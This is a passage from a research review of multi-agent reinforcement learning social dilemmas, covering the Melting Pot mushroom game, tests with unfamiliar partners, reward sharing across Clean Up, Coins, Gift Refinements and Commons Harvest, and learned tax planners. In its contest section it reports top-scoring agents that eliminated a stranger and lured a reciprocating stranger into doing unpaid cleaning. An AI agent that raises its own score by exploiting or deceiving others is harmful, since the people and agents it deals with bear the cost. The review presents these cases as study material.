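We still need evidence of how well the best selfish agent can do against each mixture of partners. Researchers could stop a set of green-eating agents and a set of red-eating agents from learning, then train one new self-interested agent with four of them as partners, varying the number of green-eaters from zero to four. Because the partners no longer change, the new agent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

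The new agent should start from a red-eating policy in half the runs and a green-eating policy in the other half. If both starts lead to the same diet, that diet is probably close to the best selfish response, and researchers can identify the game from how the diet varies across partners.

| What the new agent ends up eating | Kind of game |
|---|---|
| Mostly green, whoever its partners are | No dilemma over green |
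| Green among red-eaters, red among green-eaters | Chicken |
| Red among red-eaters, green among green-eaters | Stag Hunt |
| Mostly red, whoever its partners are | Prisoner's Dilemma, a failure of incentive |

If the two starting points lead to different diets and the green-eating agent earns more reward, the agent that stayed with red has failed to discover a better policy, and the difference is the reward it loses as a result. If the red-eating agent earns more, the curriculum agents were eating green only because the behavior persisted from their earlier training.

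The groups that supply the partners should get equal amounts of training, one through 45,000 episodes with all five players present and the other through the curriculum. A third group could go through the curriculum with green's reward to each player held at 0.4. If those agents also learn to eat green, the early bonus of 2/*n* isn't essential, and it is enough to have fewer co-players confusing the learning signal or to collect more of the regrowth.

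The analysis should test whether the differences between the curves could be due to chance. As a precedent, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) applies a combined significance test to the three conditions that Hughes and colleagues set for a social dilemma, using data from people who played Clean Up. It also makes a simpler comparison, which would work for mushrooms too. People who contributed more than their group's average collected fewer apples than their peers, but groups that contributed more collected more apples overall.

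Running everything in one program would remove the uncertainty about rules. Researchers could give SocialJax the Melting Pot rules and then change digestion times, spores and the orange penalty one at a time. Five mixtures of partners, two starting policies and five seeds make 50 runs of 18 million steps each, or 900 million steps in total. Guo and colleagues report that SocialJax runs a billion steps in under three hours in its simpler games, compared with 150 hours or more for Melting Pot with standard training software.

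Blue mushrooms need a separate test, because selfish agents have little reason to eat them in any of these conditions. Researchers could script some players to eat a set number of blue mushrooms per episode and record the group's total reward. If the total rises with the number eaten, selfish agents' avoidance of blue mushrooms is an incentive failure that hurts the group. Otherwise, the group loses nothing when they avoid them.

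## Mixed populations and unfamiliar partners

Agents that train only with one another may play badly with other players, and this problem may have distorted both published Schelling diagrams of the mushroom game. Melting Pot's standard test measures it by training agents together, then placing them in groups of unfamiliar players.

### How the test works

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the procedure. Researchers may train a population of agents in a game for as long as they like and by any method, including letting the agents see each other's observations and rewards. They then stop the learning and place some of the agents (the focal players) in groups with bots that took no part in the training (the background players). The agents know the game but get no practice with their new partners.

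Each test scenario specifies the bots, and how many players are bots and how many are agents under test. The agents under test are visitors if the bots outnumber them, and residents if they outnumber the bots. Their score is their own average return, excluding the bots' rewards.

According to *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), designers make the bots by rewarding them for the behaviour they want, then watch each one for 10 to 30 episodes to check that it behaves that way.

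Agapiou and colleagues fill each place by drawing at random from the trained agents, sometimes drawing the same agent more than once, so a population that depends on a division of labour can fail the test. Suppose one of five trained agents has learned to eat green mushrooms while the other four eat red. When three are drawn for a scenario, there is a 51% chance that none of them eats green. The 2021 paper therefore advises that populations with specialists should have several agents able to fill each role.

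### Four groups of strangers

In the mushroom scenarios, the strangers are either "cooperators", which prefer green mushrooms, or "defectors", which prefer red. No scenario has strangers that prefer blue, so the test can't measure how agents treat partners who help others for no reward.

Agapiou and colleagues describe what a successful agent should do in each case. A lone visitor among four green-eaters should exploit its hosts by eating red when it can and green otherwise. Among four red-eaters, it has to eat some green to keep mushrooms growing. Three residents can eat red exclusively if their two visitors eat green. If the visitors eat red, the residents need to eat a mix of red and green, because if they ate only green, the visitors would take the red mushrooms they left.

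The earlier model of fixed diets, with green mushrooms taking 10 steps to digest, gives a rough estimate of the rewards agents could get. The table shows the average reward per agent under test, per 100 steps.

| Strangers | Agents under test | All eat red | All eat green | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 green-eaters | 1 | 36.4 | 14.3 | 36.4 (red) |
| 4 red-eaters | 1 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 (green) |
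| 2 green-eaters | 3 | 20.0 | 14.3 | 25.2 (one green, two red) |
| 2 red-eaters | 3 | 0 | 8.6 | 10.5 (two green, one red) |

The advice holds in the model except in the third scenario, where the residents do better if one of them also eats green. That exception depends on the digestion time. If green takes 5 steps to digest, the three residents do slightly better by eating only red, at 31.1 units each compared with 30.0.

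In the second scenario, a visitor that eats green earns much less than its red-eating hosts. Guo and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when they mixed five language models in OpenSocialJax's river-cleaning game. One cooperative agent kept the apples growing for everyone but reduced its own return by doing so.

### Scoring well at the strangers' expense

An agent can raise its score by exploiting helpful strangers. In the first scenario, a visitor that eats green earns 14.3 units, the same as each of its hosts. If it eats red instead, it earns 36.4 and each host earns 11.4. The group's total still rises in this model, but the visitor's score counts only its own earnings, so 36.4 units would earn it the same score even if eating red had lowered the total.

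Exploitation also works in the mushroom scenarios because the strangers never retaliate. In some of the suite's scenarios for Coins, the stranger responds to a single stolen coin by taking coins of either colour for the next 100 steps. An agent in those scenarios earns most by cooperating, even though researchers score it on its own return.

The amount a helpful act adds to the score depends on how many agents under test are in the group. The next table counts only immediate rewards to those agents.

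| Agents under test | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A lone agent under test that eats a blue mushroom gives 3 units to the strangers and adds nothing to its own score. When several agents are under test, blue mushrooms add the most to their combined score if there are three of them, but red mushrooms add the most if there are two. The published descriptions disagree on which number applies in the last two scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues list three agents under test and two strangers. Madhushani and colleagues say they used the suite's own scenarios, but list two agents under test and three strangers.

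Researchers rescale the returns in each scenario from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best before averaging them, so a scenario where everyone earns little counts as much as one where everyone earns a lot. This limits how much exploitation can raise an agent's average score. Suppose 0 means earning nothing and 1 means earning as much as the best combination. In the fixed-diet model, agents that always eat green would then average about 0.69 over the four scenarios, and agents that always eat red about 0.45, because red-eaters earn little with defectors even though they do well with cooperators.

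Agapiou and colleagues chose the focal players' return as the main measure partly because the total return is useless in some games, such as zero-sum games, where it is always zero. They also suggested measuring the strangers' return and how equally the strangers share it.

A 2023 contest showed why those extra measures matter. It used four other Melting Pot games and drew more than 600 participants, according to Trivedi and colleagues. The teams with the highest scores often left the strangers badly off. The top-ranked entry used hand-written rules, some of which distinguished the team's own agents from strangers. In one recorded episode, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger and then shared the territory. In Clean Up, some agents started cleaning to get a reciprocating stranger to join in, then left to eat apples while the stranger kept cleaning. The organisers concluded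 that using several measures of welfare would have better prevented antisocial behaviour.

### The 2022 baselines

Agapiou and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on the whole suite. ACB (actor-critic baseline) is a standard method in which one part of the network chooses actions and another predicts reward. V-MPO uses the same network but updates the policy with a different rule. OPRE was designed for games with several players, and its network chooses among 16 broader patterns of behaviour. Agapiou's team ran each algorithm three times per game and trained every agent for a billion steps. They also trained versions whose agents shared their rewards.

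ACB scored highest on average across all the games, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. It had come last of the three in the 2021 tests. Agapiou and colleagues think it improved mainly because they added a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had. Agents that shared rewards did worse on average than self-interested ones, though they did better in several social dilemmas, including Clean Up.

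The 2022 report plots its mushroom scores without listing the numbers. Agapiou and colleagues say that agents did better than random in most games, with considerable room for improvement. That probably describes the mushroom game too, since it is not among those where agents scored close to random. They present the results as a rough guide to what standard methods could do at the time without careful tuning. In the 2023 contest, 8 of the 23 finalist teams beat the best of these baselines, but the contest did not include the mushroom game. The most recent published scores on the mushroom scenarios appear to be those of Madhushani and colleagues, also from 2023.

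### Training with partners that have different values

Madhushani and colleagues asked whether an agent performs better with unfamiliar partners if it has trained with partners whose preferences differ. They first trained five agents together with social value orientations of −15°, 0°, 60°, 75° and 90°, using the weighted-sum formula. For comparison, they trained a second population of five selfish agents. They repeated the training of both populations with three random seeds.

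The angles give the following immediate rewards for eating each colour.

| Angle | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | 0.97 | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The agents' diets broadly followed these values. Agents with low angles ate red and some orange, while those with high angles ate more green and blue. The five selfish agents, by contrast, all had similar diets.

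The rewards don't readily explain why these agents ate orange mushrooms. An agent at −15° loses reward when others gain, so it gains about 0.06 units by destroying a red mushroom that another player would have eaten. But it loses 0.97 if it would have eaten the mushroom itself, so it comes out ahead only if it would have eaten fewer than about one in sixteen of the mushrooms it destroys. These agents may have eaten orange by accident, or because a shortage of red changed what the others ate.

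Next, the researchers stopped training both populations and trained a new selfish agent against each one for a billion steps. They also tried fictitious co-play, in which the partners include saved copies (checkpoints) from earlier in training. For each partner, they used the first checkpoint, one from when it had reached half its final reward, and the last. The new agent then took Melting Pot's tests without further learning. The table gives its scores in the mushroom game and in three two-player games.

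| Training | Mushrooms | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against agents with different SVO angles | 0.619 | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 |
| Same, with earlier checkpoints | 0.764 | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 |
| Against selfish agents | 0.612 | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 |
| Same, with earlier checkpoints | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.783 |
| Selfish baseline, from the original selfish population | 0.660 | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.754 |
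| On the test scenario itself | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| None (random actions) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

### Why less skilled partners helped more

In the mushroom game, replacing selfish partners with SVO agents, which had different values, made little difference to the new agents' score. It rose by 0.007 without checkpoints and fell by 0.082 with them. Adding checkpoints raised the score by 0.145 with SVO partners and by 0.234 with selfish ones. Without checkpoints, the new agents scored below the selfish baseline, so training against only fully trained partners did not help.

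Madhushani and colleagues infer that agents learn more when they meet partners of varying skill. If they are right, the benefit would probably not be limited to the mushrooms game. But in the two-player games, adding checkpoints lowered the score in five of six comparisons and raised it by only 0.006 in the other.

One possible reason is that a poorly trained partner finds less food, leaving the new agent a larger share of whatever regrows. The new agent would then learn more easily that green mushrooms are worth eating, much like the agents that started alone in the curriculum of Willis and colleagues. Here, though, an agent got only 0.4 units from eating a green mushroom, no matter how few of its partners were skilled. If the new agents did learn to eat green mushrooms, the larger early reward in the curriculum can't be essential for learning this. Madhushani and colleagues don't report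 what the new agents ate, so this explanation remains untested.

Early checkpoints also behave differently from fully trained agents, whatever their values. An almost untrained agent may eat all four colours roughly at random. Adding checkpoints therefore varies what the partners eat as well as how skilled they are, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

It was also a weak test of whether different values help. Each group had room for four of the five SVO agents, and three of the five had angles of 60° or more. Without checkpoints, every group so formed contained at least two such agents, and the new agent never faced four defectors. If those partners ate mostly green and blue, a selfish agent usually had no reason to eat green itself, though two of the four test scenarios require it to.

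In the two-player games, the new agent met one partner at a time, sometimes a cooperator and sometimes a defector. Against the SVO agents, it learned to adapt to its partner in Stag Hunt, where it tended to match the partner's choice, and in Chicken, where it tended to do the opposite. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it always defected. A fairer mushroom experiment would include some groups with only low-angle agents and others with only high-angle agents.

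The scores are also less certain than their three decimal places suggest. They come from three seeds, and the paper does not report how much they varied between seeds. Each average covers only four scenarios, so going from the worst result to the best in one of them raises the average by 0.25. The largest effect of checkpoints, 0.234, could therefore come almost entirely from learning to eat green among four defectors.

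In the last two scenarios, copies of the new agent have to play together. The selfish baseline agents had spent half their training with copies of themselves, while the new agents had trained only with other partners. That might be why the new agents scored below the baseline when they trained without checkpoints. Separate scores for each scenario would help to show whether the problem was playing with strangers or with copies of themselves.

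## Other games where the helper or the harmed party is someone else

A blue mushroom immediately rewards everyone except its eater. Four other games in the same suites arrange gains and losses differently. In Clean Up, players clean a river so that apples can grow. In Coins, a player can take a coin that belongs to the other player. In Gift Refinements, a token triples when a player gives it away. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing back where players pick too many.

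| Game | Helpful act | What the helper gives up | What others gain | When | How the helper can benefit too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | eating blue instead of red | 1 unit, and time | 0.75 each for four players | same step | more mushrooms grow later |
| Clean Up | cleaning the river | time for picking apples | more apples to pick | once apples grow | it picks some of them |
| Coins | leaving the other player's coin | 1 unit | up to 3 units for its owner | mostly the same step | the owner shows the same restraint |
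| Gift Refinements | giving away a token | 1 unit | 3 units for one receiver | when the receiver consumes the tokens | the receiver gives something back |
| Commons Harvest | leaving an apple unpicked | 1 unit | faster regrowth nearby | often hundreds of steps later | it harvests there later |

In Mushrooms, Coins and Gift Refinements, the helper gives up 1 unit and the others end up 3 units better off. In Coins, the helper leaves the other player's coin alone, so the coin's owner avoids losing 2 units and can earn 1 unit by picking it up.

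Under reward exchange, agents pass a fixed share of their rewards to one another. In these three games, helping gives an agent more reward than not helping once the exchange ratio is above 1/3. However, the returns that Guo and colleagues measured in SocialJax show that agents need different amounts of sharing in each game, so the size of the trade is not all that matters.

| Game (players) | Individual reward | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Common reward |
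|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins (2) | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Gift Refinements (5) | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Clean Up (7) | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest, open map (7) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest, closed rooms (7) | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |

Clean Up is the only one of these games where partial sharing beats common reward. In Coins, a ratio of 0.5 is nearly as good as common reward, while in Gift Refinements even a ratio of 0.75 falls 32% short of it.

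### Clean Up: unpaid work that feeds everyone

In Clean Up, a player gets 1 unit of reward for each apple it picks. Apples grow in an orchard, but waste builds up in a nearby river and slows their growth, which stops once waste covers about 40% of the water. Cleaning the river earns no reward, and the cleaning action reaches only a short distance, so a player has to leave the orchard to use it. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, each episode starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so nobody can eat until somebody has cleaned.

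Unlike the eater of a blue mushroom, a cleaner can walk back to the orchard and eat some of the apples it helped grow. But Willis and colleagues found that at least two agents have to clean at the same time to reduce the pollution in a seven-player game, and Guo and colleagues put the minimum for apples to grow in SocialJax at three cleaners. An agent that tries cleaning alone may therefore see no apples and learn that cleaning is useless.

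This makes the return of 0 under individual reward hard to interpret. Agents may be leaving the cleaning to others, or they may never discover, together, that it works. Results from Willis and colleagues suggest that discovery matters a good deal. Their agents started from a policy trained with a single player in an easier version of the game, where pollution could not rise above 40% and any cleaning produced some apples. The agents were then trained in groups of seven, still only on their own rewards. Three of the seven cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when pollution had stopped the apples growing.

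Selfish agents clean when the alternative is to get nothing, but they stop sooner than is good for the group. In the Schelling diagram for this game, the agents labelled as defectors also tended to clean, but they let the river get dirtier before starting than the cooperators did.

### The full-time cleaner

Reward exchange changed how the group divided the work. In a recording from the end of training, one of the three part-time cleaners had become the full-time cleaner mentioned earlier, whose reward came from its share of the others' apples.

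By then, the agents had reached the last step of the exchange schedule, where each keeps a seventh of its reward and gives a seventh to each of the others, so the cleaner received as much as everyone else. It would have done nearly as well with less sharing. If agents kept 25% of their rewards, one agent only cleaned, and the other six picked equal numbers of apples, each picker would pass 12.5% of its harvest to the cleaner. The cleaner would end up with 12.5% of the total, and each picker with 14.6%.

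A player that specialised in blue mushrooms could live in the same way, producing reward only for others and depending on them to pass some back. A selfish cleaner could always return to the orchard, but a player that eats a blue mushroom cannot itself collect any of the reward it has just produced.

The recording shows one of five training runs, so it is an example of what exchange can lead to, not evidence of the usual result. Pollution in the seven-player game builds up faster than one agent can remove it, so for the river to stay clean, some of the cleaner's co-players must have kept cleaning part of the time.

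### Why partial sharing wins in Clean Up

Sharing has two opposing effects in Clean Up, the first of which is on incentives. No apples grow without cleaning, so a little cleaning can give the group many more apples. If an agent gives up one apple to clean, and the others pick more than four extra apples as a result, the agent gains overall even at an exchange ratio of 0.25. That is probably why so little sharing raised the return from 0 to 1,260.

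The second effect is on credit assignment. If seven agents pick apples randomly and independently, an agent's own apples account for 40% of the variation in its reward at a ratio of 0.5, but only 14% under common reward. An agent under common reward may therefore never learn that picking apples is worthwhile.

The number of river tiles that agents cleaned supports this explanation. Guo and colleagues report 107 tiles for the best partial-sharing ratio and 110 for common reward, yet agents with partial sharing collected nearly twice as many apples. Common reward seems to have worked well enough for learning to clean but poorly for learning to harvest. Agents could also have timed their cleaning better under partial sharing, which the tile count would not show.

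The advantage of partial sharing is much smaller in the experiments by Willis and colleagues. Their groups earned 4,613 on average when agents kept 25% of their rewards and 4,313 when they kept 18%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These agents already knew how to clean and harvest when they began exchanging rewards. If weak credit assignment mainly slows the learning of new skills, it should harm these agents less, which is consistent with the smaller gap.

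### Coins: a direct and immediate harm

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, introduced Coins, a two-player game on a small grid. Coins in two colours, one for each player, appear at random. A player gets 1 unit for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

Two players who ignore colour earn nothing on average. Each coin gives the taker 1 unit, but half of the coins they pick up belong to the other player, so each pickup also reduces the other player's reward by an average of 1. If both players take only their own coins, neither loses any reward.

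Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of agents on their own rewards and another 100 pairs on the sum of both players' rewards. The selfish agents learned to take every coin, while the agents trained on the sum learned to take only their own coins. The researchers then matched the two kinds against each other in games of fixed length. Their published scores imply the following average payoffs.

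| | Other player takes only its own coins | Other player takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only its own coins | 68 | −56 |
| Takes every coin | 109 | 2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because taking every coin earns more reward whether the partner cooperates or defects. That strengthens the earlier suspicion that the defectors in the SocialJax diagram for Coins were just playing badly with unfamiliar partners.

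The selfish agents in SocialJax showed some preference for coins of their own colour. Together they picked up about 101 of these, and their combined return of 39 implies that they also picked up about 62 of the other colour. The total of 163 is almost the same as the 164 that agents with a common reward collected, so selfishness changed who picked up which coins but hardly changed how many the pair collected. Self-interest could explain the preference without any restraint, because a player that takes a coin of its own colour gains 1 unit and also prevents the other player from taking it, which would make the first player lose 2.

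Returns rise most between ratios of 0.25 and 0.5, as the threshold of 1/3 predicts. With only two players, each keeps two thirds of its reward at a ratio of 0.5, whereas seven players would each keep a quarter.

### When restraint can pay for itself

A player who leaves a coin gains nothing directly, but can still benefit if the other player responds to that choice. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that makes this happen, using a version of tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. A single step in Coins is not clearly cooperative or selfish, so the agent does not copy individual steps.

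1. It learns two policies in training, a cooperative one and a selfish one, and starts the game with the cooperative one.
2. Whenever its partner does something other than what the cooperative policy would have done, it simulates how the game would continue after each of the two actions. The difference in the partner's expected reward is what the partner gained by deviating.
3. It adds up these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
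4. It then returns to cooperation.

A partner that took only its own coins earned 33 units more than one that took every coin when playing against the tit-for-tat agent, but 41 units less when playing against an agent that always cooperated. Two copies of the tit-for-tat agent earned 63 each, close to the 68 of two pure cooperators.

The researchers also trained new selfish agents against fixed partners. The agents learned to take every coin whether the partner always cooperated or always took everything. Against the tit-for-tat agent, they learned to leave the other player's coins alone, even though nobody had changed their rewards or made them care about the other player.

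A stricter agent, which stopped cooperating for good after one deviation, did no better than a purely selfish one. Two trained policies rarely choose the same actions even when both are cooperative, so the strict agent treated harmless differences as betrayals. Agents that judged a partner by what it gained rather than by its actions avoided this mistake.

Reciprocity of this kind requires memory, because the positions of coins and players don't reveal who took what earlier. It is also easier with two players, because an agent that starts taking its partner's coins harms only that partner. In the mushroom game, an agent that stops eating blue mushrooms withholds 0.75 units from each of its four co-players, including any who helped. A cleaner that stops cleaning likewise harms everyone. Agapiou and colleagues include scripted players in Clean Up that clean only while at least two or three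 others are cleaning, but a single free-rider can still eat apples as long as enough others keep cleaning.

### Gift Refinements: help that needs a receiver

In Gift Refinements, players collect tokens and can consume them for 1 unit each. A player can also give a token to another player, who receives three tokens of a more refined kind, each worth the same as the original. The receiver can give those away to triple them again, but only once more, so one raw token can become up to nine. A player can hold up to 15 tokens of each kind.

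Agapiou and colleagues based the game on the Trust Game from behavioural economics, in which one person sends money to another, the amount triples on the way, and the receiver decides how much to return. In their simplest example, a player gives away its only token, and the receiver returns one of the three it gets. The returned token triples too, so the first player ends up with three tokens and the second with two. Both gain, but the first player has to give before knowing whether it will get anything back.

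Selfish agents almost never gave tokens. Guo and colleagues report an average of 0.03 tokens received under individual reward, compared with 12 under the best partial-sharing ratio and 28 under common reward. They attribute the poor results of partial sharing to the particularly strong incentive to free-ride in this game.

The payoffs from a single gift don't support this. At a ratio of 0.5, the giver loses 1 unit and gets the equivalent of 1.5 from the receiver's three tokens, so giving should already benefit the giver, as leaving a coin does in Coins. But unlike leaving a coin, a gift takes more than one step to produce a reward. The giver has to find another player and hit it with a gifting beam, and the receiver has to have room for the tokens and then consume them.

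The giver's gain has to outweigh all of these losses and risks, and it is small when sharing is partial. The gain per token is 0.5 units at a ratio of 0.5, 1.25 at 0.75, and 2 under common reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, delay alone would cancel the gain at a ratio of 0.5 if the receiver waited more than about 40 steps to consume the tokens. Under common reward, the limit is about 109 steps.

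The returns also suggest how many times agents gave tokens away before consuming them. Selfish agents earned 105 units, presumably by consuming raw tokens. A group that collected the same number would earn about 315 if it gave each token away once, and about 945 if it refined every token twice. The returns of 299 and 342 under partial sharing are close to one gift per token. The 505 under common reward would require a second gift for some tokens, so a receiver holding three tokens would have to find another partner instead of consuming them. Without counts for each kind of token, this is only a plausible reading.

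The result for Gift Refinements at a ratio of 0.75 (mean 342, standard deviation 65) is identical to the result for the mushroom game at 0.25, so one of them may be a copying error. The conclusion does not depend on the 0.75 result, because the return of 299 at a ratio of 0.5 is also far below 505.

### Commons Harvest: harm by taking too much

In Commons Harvest, the selfish act is the ordinary act of picking an apple, which earns a reward of 1 but means fewer apples grow back. An empty spot with at least three apples nearby has a 0.025 probability of regrowing at each step. On average, regrowth takes 40 steps with three or more apples nearby, 200 with two, and 1,000 with one. If there are no apples nearby, nothing grows there again.

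Everyone who harvests in the area bears this loss, including the player that caused it. A lone player has no reason to pick the last apple in a patch, except near the end of an episode. In a group, if one player leaves the last apple, another may take it.

This race is why the open map needs so much sharing. If another agent is about to take the last apple anyway, leaving it is worth only the exchange ratio to the first agent, while taking it is worth 1. At a ratio of 0.75, an agent surrounded by careless harvesters still does better by taking the apple. It becomes indifferent to who gets the apple only under common reward.

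Walls reduce the problem on the closed map, where apples grow in two rooms with one entrance each and a player can use a beam to keep others out. At a ratio of 0.25, the return there was 191, compared with 70 on the open map. A player that controls a room keeps the benefit of its own restraint, so less of the harm from picking falls on others. Walls can't confine the reward from a blue mushroom, which goes to all the other players wherever they are.

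Common reward did best on every Commons Harvest map, even though it weakens credit assignment as much as in Clean Up. A likely reason is that laziness does little harm in Commons Harvest, because an agent that hardly picks any apples leaves more to regrow for others to harvest. In Clean Up, agents that don't pick apples waste a supply that others worked to create.

### Comparing self-interest levels

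Willis and colleagues estimated self-interest levels of 25% to 29% for Clean Up and 29% to 33% for Commons Harvest, which suggests that the conflict between individual and group interests is slightly stronger in Clean Up.

The difference between the games is not robust, because it depends on the cutoff for significance. The researchers picked the largest share whose average return was not significantly worse than the best, counting a p-value below 0.1 as significant. In Clean Up, keeping 29% gave a return of 4,173 compared with the best of 4,613, with a p-value of 0.06. At the more common cutoff of 0.05, 29% would have qualified, and both games would have had a level between 29% and 33%.

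The SocialJax results agree well with the estimate for Clean Up, where the best ratio was 0.5, which for seven players means keeping 25%. They do not agree well for Commons Harvest, where agents on the open map had to share everything equally, keeping only 14%, by the rule Guo and colleagues used. The two studies used different maps and training methods, and the agents trained by Willis and colleagues had learned to harvest alone before they met rivals.

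The starting point also mattered in another test by Willis and colleagues. Agents moved straight from single-player training into a full group learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated self-interest level, though they learned more slowly. The level therefore depends on how the agents are trained as well as on the game, and small differences between levels shouldn't carry much weight.

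### What an immediate benefit tests

When a helpful act benefits others in the same step, an agent that receives part of their reward gets its share immediately, so it doesn't have to connect the act with a much later event. If such agents help and selfish agents don't, the most likely cause is the reward they train on. In Clean Up, sharing could also have helped agents discover what cleaning does, so an improvement there is weaker evidence of why selfish agents failed.

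Coins tests incentives more purely than the mushroom game does, because new coins appear at random whatever the players take, whereas eating a mushroom changes which mushrooms grow later. For the same reason, Coins can't show whether agents are able to look after a resource. Clean Up and Commons Harvest test that, but a poor result in either can come from selfishness, short-sightedness or weak exploration.

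Comparing different games can't isolate the effect of delay, because the games also differ in group size and required skills. Delay alone does not predict how well common reward works. In Clean Up, the return was about 45% lower with common reward than with the best partial ratio, but common reward was the best option in Gift Refinements and Commons Harvest, where benefits are also delayed. Hughes and colleagues tested delay more directly by keeping the game fixed and delaying only the extra penalty for unequal rewards. The penalty no longer helped when it was delayed.

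### What holds across the games

In all nine SocialJax games, agents trained on individual reward earned less than agents with any amount of exchange. With the penalty form of social value orientation, the return was also highest at the most altruistic angle in all nine games. Giving weight to other agents' rewards therefore helps in a wide range of designs, whether the benefit is immediate or delayed and whether it goes to one agent or to all. The exception is the Melting Pot mushroom game, where exchange did not help selfish agents that had already learned to eat green mushrooms.

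Too much concern for others can waste resources. On the open Commons Harvest map, agents with the most altruistic angle left about 38 apples unpicked and earned 255 units, while agents with a common reward left 24 and earned 420. Guo and colleagues suggest that the altruistic agents held back so that others could have the apples.

The best way to encourage cooperation also depends on whether cooperating means acting or refraining. Hughes and colleagues found that a penalty for earning more than others worked well in Clean Up, where an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce the gap by cleaning. The same penalty helped only a little in their version of Commons Harvest. A penalty for earning less than others worked better there, because agents that fell behind fined those who over-harvested. One such agent in a group of five was enough, though the fines used up much of what the group gained.

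## Taxes, payments, contracts and sanctions

Economists' standard remedy for externalities is to charge people for the harm their actions do to others, or pay them for the benefit. They call the charge a Pigovian tax, after Arthur Pigou, and a carbon tax is the best-known example. A Pigovian tax or payment depends on what the agent did, whereas under reward exchange an agent passes on a fixed share of everything it earns.

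### The price of a blue mushroom

An agent that eats a blue mushroom instead of a red one gives up 1 unit of reward, plus the reward from any red mushrooms it could have eaten if it had not been frozen. It gains only if someone pays it more than that. The other four players together gain 3 units, so they can make that payment and still gain if the eater gives up less than 3. The table's figures include only immediate rewards and apply when red and blue mushrooms are equally far away.

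| Digestion times from | Steps to the next mushroom | Payment must exceed | Can the others afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agapiou and colleagues | 4 | 3.50 | no |
| Agapiou and colleagues | 8 | 2.25 | yes |
| Madhushani and colleagues | 4 | 4.75 | no |
| Madhushani and colleagues | 8 | 2.88 | yes |
| Guo and colleagues | 4 | 1.71 | yes |
| Guo and colleagues | 8 | 1.56 | yes |

If the payment needed to get an agent to eat blue mushrooms is more than the others gain, the group earns more by eating red, so there is nothing to correct. Regrowth increases what the others gain from blue. With mushrooms 4 steps apart, three spores per meal and one generation of offspring, the others gain 4.9 units and need to pay 3.0 if blue takes 10 steps to digest. If it takes 15 steps, they gain 4.1 and would have to pay 4.5.

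If the others pay the eater the full 3 units, the eater compares 3 units for blue with 1 for red over the time each takes. The group would make the same comparison, so nobody has to know how far apart the mushrooms are. But full payment leaves the others with none of the immediate gain, while a smaller payment leaves them some. If freezing had no downside, each could pay 0.3 and keep 0.45, and the eater would get 1.2.

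The scheme also has to set payments for the other colours. Suppose it pays 3 units for blue and nothing for green, in a game with SocialJax's digestion times. A selfish agent would then walk 20 steps to a blue mushroom instead of 4 steps to a green one, although the green one adds more to welfare per step. Paying 1.6 for green, which is its value to the other players, would correct this.

A tax on red is not enough by itself. If it takes the whole unit, the agent gets nothing from eating either red or blue, so it has no reason to eat either. Taxes suit the orange mushroom better. In the earlier example of a map with 20 reds, the other players lose up to 4 units when an agent eats an orange one, and they lose less when there are fewer reds. The right tax therefore depends on the number of reds on the map.

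Researchers have built several systems in which agents or a central planner learn such payments. None of the studies below tested its method on the mushroom game, so the applications to mushrooms are calculations.

### A planner that learns the tax

*LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) adds a central tax planner to the game. At each step, the planner observes the whole state, every agent's action and reward, and the balance of a "bank" that holds unspent taxes. It sets a tax rate for each agent's reward, decides how much of the bank to spend, and divides that amount among the agents as allowances. The planner is also a learning agent, and its reward is the sum of everyone's rewards, with a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance. The other agents learn at the same time from their rewards after tax.

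Such a planner could immediately compensate an agent that eats a blue mushroom. The mushroom gives each of the other agents 0.75 units at once, and a 40% tax on those rewards raises 1.2 units for the eater.

The theory behind the method has two problems. Hua and colleagues define an agent's externality as the total welfare lost when it departs from the best joint plan while everyone else follows it. The agent's own gain offsets part of that loss, so the measure understates the harm to others. If an agent gains 1 unit by making the others lose 1.5, welfare falls by 0.5, and a tax of 0.5 still leaves the agent ahead. For red against blue, the tax would be 2 units, which is enough. The published formula also adds the lost welfare to the agent's reward, which would reward harm, but the proof works only if the tax is subtracted. These problems may matter little in practice, because the planner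 learns its rates by trial and error instead of calculating them from the formula.

The researchers tested the planner in Escape Room, a small game in which a player earns 10 units for leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever. Any other change of position loses the player 1 unit, so pulling the lever doesn't benefit the player who does it. Ordinary selfish agents failed completely, but the planner got its groups to the best possible totals, 9 units with two players and 8 with three, by taxing the player who left and rewarding those who pulled the lever.

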